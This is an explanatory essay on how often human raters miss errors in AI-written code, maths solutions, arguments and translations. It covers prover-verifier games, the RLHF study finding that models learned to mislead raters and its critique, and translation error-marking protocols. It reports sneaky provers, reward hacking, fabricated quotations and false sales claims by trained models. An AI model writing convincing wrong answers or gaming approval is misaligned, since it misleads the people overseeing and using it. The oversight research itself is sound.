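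The 52% error rate and CriticGPT's performance do not describe current models. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs in language models' solutions than in the human solutions in its dataset. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) still describes bugs as widespread in such code, and says that some problems that depend on specialised knowledge or complex meaning are hard to fix automatically and still need a person. In 2024, OpenAI had already warned that ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler and harder for trainers to spot.

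Reviewers now have more code to check. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, argues that the hard part of software engineering has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. MacIver (2016), summarising an older book on code review, reports that reviews become less effective beyond about 200 lines or as they approach an hour. A reviewer who reads 200 lines in an hour spends 18 seconds on each line. If AI agents produce ten times as much code and the reviewer gets no extra time, each line gets 1.8 seconds.

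The reviewer could instead keep to 18 seconds a line and read only a tenth of the code. If careful reading catches half the bugs and the tenth is a random sample, this finds 5% of all bugs. Skimming everything is better if it catches more than 5%, which it might for obvious bugs but not for subtle ones. Careful reading is more worthwhile if the reviewer can pick the parts where bugs are likely or would do the most damage.

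Companies now use AI to review much of the code that people don't have time to read. By October 2025, according to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. At 50 minutes each, the median time in the CriticGPT study, people would need more than 83,000 hours to review one day's changes, which is a day's work for over 10,000 people.

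The AI reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely on its own. Programmers altered the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. These figures measure how often programmers acted on the comments, but not how many bugs the reviewer missed.

To study misses, Trębacz and colleagues tested whether the AI reviewer could find problems that people had already confirmed. When they gave it less computation, its detection rate fell faster on code from Codex than on human-written code. The test left out any bug that neither people nor the earlier AI reviewer had found. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a clean AI review as a guarantee, since it can make further checks seem unnecessary, as a fluent answer can.

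More recent AI reviewers sometimes point out a defect and approve the code anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches (small code changes meant to fix a reported problem). Claude Haiku, at its high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches, but in 16 of those cases it described the defect in its review. It may have judged that the problem report did not require the behaviour in question. A programmer who read the reviews as well as the verdicts would have a chance to catch those 16.

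There were also 27 reviews in which the models rejected a patch that the test labelled correct. In 24 of these, the complaint described a real defect, and in 18 of those 24, the official fix had the same defect. Someone who scored the models against the labels alone would have counted all 27 as false alarms.

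## Checking a maths solution in 45 seconds

The contractors who reviewed ChatGPT's code for OpenAI typically spent 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. In another OpenAI study from the same year, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), contractors had 45 seconds to judge a solution to a grade-school maths problem, without a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. The test measured legibility, meaning how easily a reader can follow a solution and spot any errors in it. Contractors made more mistakes when they judged solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer.

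In the main experiment, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. About half of the solutions were correct, so guessing would be wrong about half the time. The instructions warned contractors that they might not have time to read everything and told them to guess if time ran out. OpenAI paid them for finishing, did not tell them whether they were right, and limited each person to four hours in total to reduce the effects of practice and fatigue.

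The sample problem is to add up the weights of five coloured animals and a container. The question and solution together are more than 200 words long, so someone who reads four words a second would run out of time before the end. The solution also contains the statement that "the pink frog is a green toad". The contractor has to work out that this is a clumsy way of saying the two animals weigh the same, not a mistake in the maths. The final answer, 260 pounds, is correct.

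The researchers left out four contractors who did no better than chance, so the reported accuracy is higher than that of the full group OpenAI hired. They also counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was correct, although they had told contractors to judge the whole solution. A contractor who rejected a solution because of a faulty step would therefore have been marked wrong if its final answer was right.

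### Training only for the right answer

The researchers trained the model for correctness by having it solve problems and using a program to compare its final answers with the known ones. Reinforcement learning then made solutions that ended in a right answer more likely. The reward did not depend on whether anyone could follow the working. The solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

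Contractors judged solutions the model wrote before this training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000 steps. They were slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions. The paper plots their accuracy without giving exact figures, but OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions. Since guessing gives an error rate of 50%, the original error rate was probably not much above 25%. If it rose from 15% to 30%, for example, and contractors erred equally often on right and wrong solutions, d′ would fall from 2.07 to 1.05.

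These accuracy figures do not separate misses from false alarms. The decline was largest on problems the model could not solve reliably, which are also where a check is most useful.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep the solutions readable by training the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, whose initial training used about a thousandth as much computation. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The larger model then writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The researchers add both kinds to the verifier's training data and start another round, so a trick that worked once is less likely to work again.

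Under the exact reward, a wrong solution that is fairly convincing to the verifier earns more than a correct one that is unconvincing. The software subtracts the average verifier score from each solution's score, and any solution left at or below zero earns −1, whether its answer is right or wrong. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 0.5 above average earns 0.5, and a wrong one with the same score earns −0.5.

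Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged them about as well as solutions from before the training, and the model solved many more problems than it had before. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the legible model kept half of the improvement in accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the legible model's accuracy at 60% and the correctness-only model's at 80%, which would mean the original model got about 40% right.

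The verifier's size also mattered. The model produced repetitive nonsense with a verifier ten times smaller still, while with one as large as the model, it solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read. A small model can therefore substitute for a hurried person, but only within a certain range of ability.

The sneaky solutions became harder to catch. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36, an error that anyone who knows their times tables can see. A later one calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is right, as in the $96 jacket answer, so a rater has to go back to the question to find the error.

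People's accuracy on sneaky solutions also fell over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten contractors had one minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month. Subtler errors or fatigue could explain the fall, whereas practice would have raised accuracy.

### Rewriting finished solutions

The legibility tax may be partly avoidable. Kirchner's team used the same text as the model's working and as its explanation to the reader, so requiring clarity also constrained how the model solved the problem. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and having a second explain the result.

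Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and it did 99.8% of the time on new problems. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct. A single model trained with a method similar to Kirchner's reached only 22.3%, although Kim and Lee note that it might have done better if it could have reasoned privately before writing its solution.

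The paper did not test the rewritten solutions on people. The rewrites generally became shorter and better organised, which could help or hinder a rater. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and the translator keeps its wrong answers. People may find these harder to reject if the working is tidy. The training discourages especially convincing rewrites of wrong answers, but only an experiment with human raters could show whether that is enough.

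### Whether more time would help

OpenAI never compared the 45-second limit with unlimited time on the same solutions. The one-minute pilot can't serve as that comparison because it used different solutions and conditions. More time would probably help people with solutions that had only become longer, but do little for solutions that had become unintelligible. Allowing 29 minutes per judgement instead of 45 seconds would also raise the total time for the 15,983 judgements from at most 200 hours to about 7,700.

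*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of long answers in which experts marked the errors. The researchers chose medical exam questions that were difficult for GPT-4 and asked doctors to evaluate its answers, with access to the internet. The doctors reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. On the questions the researchers considered reliable, a single clinician flagged 44% of the flawed answers and 8% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.26 and a c of 0.77, a strong leaning towards approval.

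If that clinician worked at a similar pace to the others, half an hour was not enough to catch most of the errors. Lack of knowledge may have been a bigger obstacle than lack of time. When the doctors answered the questions themselves, each agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. Some of those disagreements may reflect differences between British and American practice, since most of the doctors worked in Britain and the questions came from the United States.

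Warning the doctors about the model's errors did not reliably help either. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told them that the model had got only about 20% right. One doctor's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, but the other nine together still agreed with it 54% of the time.

Experts did much better on other material in the collection. The table shows their results, including how often they correctly identified the flaw when there was one.

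| Material | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | Right flaw identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92% | 7% | 60% |
| Legal arguments, by sentence | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| Surgical arguments, by sentence | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Arguments about Lojban grammar, by sentence | 87% | 1% | 87% |

The rates for individual sentences are high partly because the researchers left out sentences on which the original annotators disagreed. The surgical figures also combine the votes of three clinicians.

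People can reject an argument without knowing what is wrong with it. With the arguments about programs, participants flagged 92% of the flawed ones but identified the right flaw in only 60%. When an argument reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning, they identified the flaw 26% of the time. Kirchner's contractors gave only a verdict, so any wrong solutions they rejected for the wrong reason still count towards their accuracy.

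The medical errors were possible to find. In Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), the published version of *FindTheFlaws*, OpenAI's o3 model identified the right flaw in 80% of the flawed medical answers, compared with the clinician's 34%. Another AI model scored whether each description matched the expert's, so the exact rates depend partly on its scoring.

### Longer checks by people without expertise

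In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people about seven minutes per question, nearly ten times as long as Kirchner's contractors had. Each person answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, and could ask GPT-3.5 about them. The researchers told participants that the model was usually right, and its initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Participants scored 71%, while anyone who always accepted the model's initial answer would have scored 75%.

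Each participant had one question on which the model's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (38%) ended up answering that question correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. The overall score of 71% implies that participants rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. The chance of a £6 bonus made no significant difference, but the bonus depended on whether GPT-3.5 answered similar questions better after seeing the participant's conversations, not directly on the participant's own accuracy.

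Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better when the model's initial answer was wrong, although their overall improvement was not statistically significant. Seeing the opposing case may therefore help more than spending extra minutes on one side. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

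Recchia's team also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues. People who exchanged more than one message with a model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. They may have talked for longer about the questions they found hardest, so the conversations did not necessarily mislead them.

The way a model sets out its reasoning can affect how well people check it, even when the reasoning is short. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* used solutions of about four steps, some with a planted error. Participants found the faulty step in 95.5% of flawed solutions written as plain step-by-step reasoning, but in 52% of those that applied a general template to the problem. False alarm rates ranged from 8% for plain reasoning to 21% for solutions divided into smaller problems. Participants most often chose this last format as the best for locating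 errors.

These detection rates probably overstate how often raters catch errors in ordinary work. Each participant looked for errors in six versions of the same problem, so someone who had worked out the answer once could use it to check the rest. The 50 participants also gave at most 50 judgements per format, divided between flawed and sound solutions.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of repetition by showing each of 800 people only one argument. A model had generated the arguments, each from a picture and a short description of a situation, about whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. People flagged 69% of the arguments with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound arguments. Confident wording made them less likely to report an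 error.

A missing step, like missing information in a medical paper, leaves no wrong sentence to notice, so raters may miss it even on a second reading. Detection rates stayed about the same when Park and colleagues excluded people who answered quickly, so careless rushing does not seem to explain the misses. But people set their own pace, and those who took longer may have found the argument more confusing, so this comparison cannot show how many more errors the same people would have caught with extra time.

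## Whether training on human approval makes errors harder to catch

In the 45-second experiment, contractors found maths solutions harder to judge after OpenAI had trained the model only to get the right answer. Chatbot developers also train on human approval, which rewards an answer for looking right. Wen and colleagues tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to catch. After the training, raters approved more of the models' answers and missed many more of the wrong ones, although hardly any more of the answers were right. Other researchers have since found serious faults in how Wen's team trained the models, so the study is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first seemed.

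Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, did the three-minute reading task from the first section, in which a model argues for one of two answers about a long passage. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers hired 45 readers and 20 programmers but dropped those who did badly in practice rounds, including readers who agreed with whatever the model argued. Crowd workers who hadn't been screened this way would probably miss more errors.

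The raters judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which, and nobody saw the same question twice. A correct verdict on a reading question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. For programs, a rater who claimed to be certain earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one, while a rater who claimed to be 75% sure earned $4 or $2. Answering "unsure" always paid $2. A rater who tossed a coin and claimed certainty would earn $5 on average, more than twice the pay for "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

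The researchers trained a small language model for each task, and trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from verdicts on similar arguments that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test rule correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between raters (0.63). The full set of tests correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

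### Miss rates before and after training

The table shows how often raters missed and caught wrong answers. An answer counts as caught if the rater called it wrong or was unsure.

| Task and source of the reward | Missed before | Missed after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
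| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

These rates cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each setting, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. If each answer received one verdict, the margin of error on each increase is about plus or minus 13 percentage points. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading settings and for nine of the ten programmers, so the effect wasn't limited to a few gullible people. The programmers' result barely reached statistical significance because there were only ten of them.

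Raters could also miss more errors simply by becoming readier to approve everything. The published figures are enough to check this. If A is the share of all answers that raters approve, C the share that are right and E the share that raters misjudge, then

wrong answers approved = (E + A − C) / 2

right answers rejected = (E − A + C) / 2

Both results are shares of all answers. With the Chatbot Arena reward, misjudgements rose from 40.8% to 48.2% and approval rose by 9.4 points. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the study, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points. The share of answers that were wrong but approved therefore rose by 9.3 points, while the share that were right but rejected fell by 1.9 points. If raters had only become more willing to approve answers, the two figures would have moved by similar amounts, because about half the answers were right.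 Most of the change must have come from raters becoming worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The results were worse in the other reading setting, where misjudgements rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from random guessing. Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points. If correctness stayed the same, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and rejections of right answers by 4.8. On programs, misjudgements rose from 31.3% to 45.7% and approval rose by 14.3 points. On the same assumption, almost all the extra mistakes were approvals of wrong programs.

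### What changed in the arguments and programs

The raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained model as the original. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on programs from the trained model and 540 on those from the original. They also wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the trained model's programs.

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The original also made more obvious errors about cause and effect and tended to contradict itself, for instance by defending answer A and then switching to B, while the trained model argued for one answer throughout. In one example, about funding for open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. The rater agreed and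 cited the statistics as a reason.

Raters therefore missed more errors partly because the warning signs had disappeared. A rater with three minutes can notice that an argument contradicts itself without opening the passage. If the argument is consistent, the rater has to compare it with the passage, and even that may not be enough. In another example, the question was whether the Belphins in a science fiction story were robots or aliens. Both versions of the model wrongly chose aliens, but the trained one quoted lines from the story that seemed to support this. A rater could find those lines in the story and still approve the wrong answer.

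Wrong programs also became harder to catch after training. Those from the original model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five. In one comparison, only the trained model's program fooled the rater, although it passed just 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original's passed 58.3%. If a rater writes three simple tests and a wrong program has a 40% chance of failing each one, the rater catches it 78% of the time. If training cuts that chance to 10%, the rater catches it 27% of the time, even though the program may be no closer to correct. The reward encouraged this because a program only had to pass two easy tests to earn it.

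Training also made wrong programs harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that a reader can check separately) and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely more on their tests. Raters often began by looking for lines that might crash on unusual input, and the trained model wrote fewer such lines.

To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness improved, and miss rates rose far less than with the other rewards. On the reading task, this was partly because the explanations were unconvincing and left raters unsure, which counts as catching the error. Kirchner's contractors had more trouble judging solutions from a model trained for correctness, but that model worked out its answer in the text they were judging. In the reading task, the model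 stated its answer first, and the reward ignored the argument that followed.

The researchers also tried an automatic detector designed to find signs of deceit in a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on the programming model trained with the two-test reward, although a similar detector had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code when a trigger was present.

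### Missing text in the training

The most serious challenge to the study is Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They examined the code and found that both reward models for the reading task received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but could not check whether the story supported it.

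The model in training was given only the beginning of each story, because the code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. If 88% are unanswerable, a model that guesses on those and gets all the others right will score only about 56%. Training could therefore hardly improve the answers, whatever it did to the arguments. When Chandna's team repeated the original training, the resulting model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

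The control experiment with true answers could not have exposed the fault in the reward models, because it didn't use them.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, this time giving both models the full story. The full text did not fit into the original model, Llama 2, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it stayed at around 50%. They no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as a rising reward with falling accuracy.

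When the researchers cut the text as before but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the answers failed to improve, but not necessarily the reward hacking. The reward hacking may have gone away because of the newer model or the new instructions, which the researchers did not test separately. They write elsewhere that the missing text was entirely responsible for it, but this result is evidence against that.

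Their definition also leaves out a case that matters for raters, in which the reward rises while accuracy stays flat. Something other than correctness is then earning the extra reward, possibly more persuasive writing. Only people judging the answers could determine whether it is, and Chandna's team did not repeat the human study. They also retrained only one of the three settings.

In the programming task, the experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit may have rewarded dense code that raters found hard to read. But most of the descriptions were complete, and the trained model's programs fooled people by passing simple tests, which the reward would have encouraged even without these limits. The critique is therefore weaker for this task than for the reading task.

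### The reply

Chandna and colleagues first posted their critique online in December 2025, along with a reply from the original researchers. According to the reply, the reward models were flawed by design, to simulate flawed human supervision, and the researchers withheld the story because people in a hurry can't check a long text for every answer. They said they had not told the model to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception directly. They also noted that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones.

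The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. At four words a second, someone can read about 720 words in three minutes, or roughly a fifth of an average passage, and can choose which fifth. The reward model saw none of the passage. The original researchers also pointed out that Khan's judges had not seen the story, but those judges had other help. Software marked which quotations appeared in the story, and judges could either question the model or read an opposing argument.

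The reply also describes the study as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a known flaw in order to study the consequences. That is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which presented its training as standard practice and contrasted it with earlier work that used rewards designed to be exploited. Other researchers also took the training to be standard. *The Policy Cliff*, which came out before the critique, cites the results as evidence of a "performance illusion" in standard RLHF.

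### Other evidence that optimising for approval misleads people

Khan and colleagues also found that optimising for approval can make judgements worse, even when no model is trained. They had a language model write several arguments for an assigned answer and used another model to pick the most persuasive. As the arguments became more persuasive, an AI judge became less accurate if a single adviser argued for either the right or the wrong answer, but more accurate if two advisers argued for opposite answers. Human judges were right 78% of the time with a single adviser and 88% with two, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. Whether optimising for approval harms judgement seems to depend on whether anyone has a reason to point out the errors.

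In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation. The assistant could see each product's features and the customer could not, but it still learned to make false claims, for instance that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. In a study with 200 people, customers rated this assistant 3.74 out of 5 at first, but 2.65 after learning whether their purchase met their needs. They regretted 64% of their purchases. A second assistant, trained on ratings that the simulated customer gave after seeing the outcome, scored 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards, and customers regretted 23% of their purchases.

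These customers could not have caught the false claims however long they looked, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people miss errors they could have found. The training ratings also came from an AI model. But the experiment does separate two of the faults in the reading study. The assistant still made false claims when it had the facts and the judge didn't, but letting the judge see the outcome largely prevented this.

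*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, while four kinds of misleading language became more common, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The paper doesn't report how often people noticed the misleading language.

Real users can create the same incentive. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained on simple positive reactions from users. The model received more of these reactions in live tests, but the training also created ways to game the feedback. Chandna and colleagues accept that companies have run into this problem in practice, and they call feedback from hired raters "importantly different" from user feedback. A developer can at least tell hired raters to look for errors, but they often miss them.

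### Which findings survive

The critique of how the researchers trained the models doesn't affect the finding that raters miss many errors. Even before that training, carefully selected raters who were offered a bonus for accuracy approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers.

It also doesn't change the finding that answers from these particular trained models were harder to judge. The arguments and programs that raters judged were more misleading, whatever had gone wrong in training. The evidence is better for the reading task, which had more raters, than for the programming task.

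The study does not establish that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the programming reward used no human ratings. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead and think the risk is plausible, but they expect the true effect to be smaller than reported. Testing this would require training a model with the full text and then repeating the human study, which nobody seems to have done.

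Such a study might find that raters miss a larger share of wrong answers but approve fewer of them overall. In the corrected training, wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of all answers. If raters' miss rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, the share of all answers that were wrong and approved would fall from about 24% to 20%. It would rise only if raters missed more than 85% of the remaining errors. The trained model would be better for users, but developers who relied on raters to find its remaining mistakes would catch a smaller share of them.

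### The untested time limit

All of Wen's raters had limited time, so the study can't show how many misses the time limit caused. The questions were answerable, since people without a time limit had supplied the gold labels. Khan and colleagues cite 89% accuracy for people who answered the harder questions about similar stories with access to the text. Wen's raters judged only about 58% of answers correctly even before the training, but they were different people from those in Khan's figure and were also reading arguments that were often wrong.

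An experimenter could give some raters three minutes and others half an hour, and show both groups answers from before and after training. Extra time would probably help most with invented quotations, because a rater can search the passage for them. Misleading selections of real quotations would take longer to expose, because the rater might have to read the whole story, which takes about a quarter of an hour at four words a second, and then decide what the quoted lines mean.

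## Marking errors in translations instead of scoring them

Wen's raters judged each answer as a whole, which a person can do without finding a specific error. An employer could instead ask raters to mark every error they see. Machine translation offers the best comparison of the two approaches, because researchers have had people judge the same translations both ways.

Much of this work centres on WMT, an annual conference that runs a competition for translation systems. In 2018, a research team claimed that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. According to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), the team's raters were bilingual crowd workers who judged sentences in isolation, so they couldn't detect errors that show up only in context.

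Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested whether expert raters and a stricter protocol would change such results. They took texts from the 2020 competition and had people judge ten translations of each. Humans had produced three of the ten translations into German and two of the ten into English. Using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators highlighted each error, chose its type, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and rated its severity. A major error may mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but harmless. Each error adds a penalty to its segment, usually a sentence or a paragraph.

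| Mark | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |
| Whole segment too garbled to mark | 25 |

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping rankings stable and telling systems apart. Raters marked at most five errors per segment, so the worst possible score is 25.

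Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, give an example sentence about transplanting collards, kale and chard. The German translation has cabbages instead of collards and lard instead of chard. If a rater marks the lard as a major error and the cabbages as a minor one, the penalty is 5 + 1 = 6. A misplaced comma that doesn't affect the meaning would raise it to 6.1.

### Expertise or protocol

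Professionals who mark errors differ from crowd workers who give scores in both expertise and task, so Freitag and colleagues added two more groups, one of crowd workers and one of professionals who were not in the MQM group. Both gave each segment an overall score from 0 to 6. The table shows how some of the translations ranked, alongside the competition's original ranking.

| Translation | Original ranking | Crowd, overall score | Professionals, overall score | Professionals, marked errors |
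|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, human | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| German, OPPO system | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| English, human | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| English, DiDi system | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| English, THUNLP system | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, and their rankings were almost identical. Switching from crowd workers to professionals therefore changed the rankings much more than switching from scoring to marking. Part of the difference between crowd workers and professionals may be noise, because crowd workers scored each segment once and professionals scored it three times.

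Crowd workers may also have preferred literal translations, which are easier to compare with the source text. They ranked the paraphrase, an existing translation that linguists had reworded as much as they could, below two machine translations. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found a similar preference among crowd workers. But the paraphrase also came last in the original German ranking by researchers and translators, so lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation.

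For the English translations, marking errors did not make human translations stand out from machine translations any more clearly than overall scores did, although Freitag and colleagues argue that it reveals a larger gap. The gap is larger in points, but the two methods use different scales. Professionals' overall scores put the lower-ranked human translation 0.26 points ahead of the best machine, and the best and worst machines were 0.14 points apart. With marked errors, these differences were 1.41 and 0.82 points. With both methods, the human lead was a little under twice the difference between the best and worst machines.

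The two protocols agreed much less about individual segments, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. A competition can average over thousands of segments, but a reward model learns from individual judgements, so the choice of protocol could matter more in training than it did here. We can't tell from this correlation which protocol was more accurate, because nobody had planted errors in the translations.

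### Finding a place and naming a fault

A rater who gives a translation 4 out of 6 can stop reading as soon as they form an impression. To mark an error, the rater has to find a place in the text and say what is wrong with it. Freitag and colleagues think this protects unusual but correct translations, since a rater who dislikes one may find nothing to mark.

But marking nothing takes no effort, so a rater who wants to save time has a reason to leave errors unmarked.

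Kocmi and colleagues had ten experienced professionals apply MQM to German translations that other professionals had already marked for WMT. The new group marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with 3.37 for the earlier group. Even if every new mark matched an earlier one, the new group found only 16% of the errors marked earlier. The earlier group may have been too strict, but the protocol clearly doesn't guarantee a thorough search.

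The new group wasn't consistent over time either. When the same people repeated the task two months later, they marked an overlapping error in only about 30% of cases. If all their marks were real errors and the second attempt was independent of the first, their detection rate was also about 30%. The rate was higher if some of the original marks were false alarms that they dropped the second time.

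Kocmi and colleagues also replaced parts of some translations with random words. In their example, a sentence about a postponed meeting ends in "squirrels tense". The professionals using MQM marked only 76% of these passages.

### A cheaper compromise

MQM is expensive. It needs trained experts, who can cost twice as much as other bilingual raters, and Kocmi and colleagues estimate that marking a segment can cost up to ten times as much as scoring it. Freitag and colleagues calculated that a reliable ranking takes about 950 marked segments per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. At 49 seconds per segment, the typical pace of Kocmi's MQM raters, the marking would take about 13 hours per system for English to German and 51 for Chinese to English.

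Kocmi and colleagues therefore proposed error span annotation (ESA). Raters highlight errors and mark each one as major or minor, but don't name its type. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. Raters typically took 34 seconds per segment instead of 49. Both methods put 95% of system pairs in the same order as the earlier professionals had.

Raters can still take some of the shortcut with the final score, because they can lower it without marking anything. ESA raters gave the version with random words a lower score 86% of the time but marked the nonsense only 56% of the time. Some of the lower scores may be due to chance. If raters scored that version lower half the time when they missed the nonsense, they noticed it in 72% of cases. The ESA raters were less specialised than the MQM group, so the protocol may not explain all of the difference in marking.

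### WMT in 2025 and 2026

WMT has since adopted ESA. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that raters used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that included them, so raters now check far better machine translations than they did in 2020.

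The organisers dropped their quality-control checks, which they considered costly and unreliable. Instead, all the raters for a language pair completed one task in common, which shows how strict each rater is compared with the others but can't reveal an error they all miss.

Raters averaged between 23 seconds per segment (English to Ukrainian) and 101 seconds (English to Italian). The two Ukrainian raters spent about 0.3 seconds per word of the original. Someone who reads four words a second would need about half a second per word to read both the original and the translation. The raters judged 19 translations of each text, so they probably didn't reread the original every time. Their scores still correlated at 0.64, higher than for most language pairs, and the organisers found that speed did not predict agreement.

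WMT (2026) announced a contrastive evaluation for 2026, in which raters see several translations of the same text together. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this with professional translators and Japanese translations. When raters saw three translations at once instead of one, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two raters' scores fell from 20 to 17 points.

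Zouhar and colleagues expected finding a mistake in one translation to help raters find mistakes in the others. But raters marked fewer errors when they saw three translations, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. They may have raised fewer false alarms or missed more errors, and without planted errors we can't tell which. In a smaller test with one translation at a time, clearer instructions and a tutorial raised the number of marks from 2.8 to 3.5 per segment and the time from 151 to 167 seconds.

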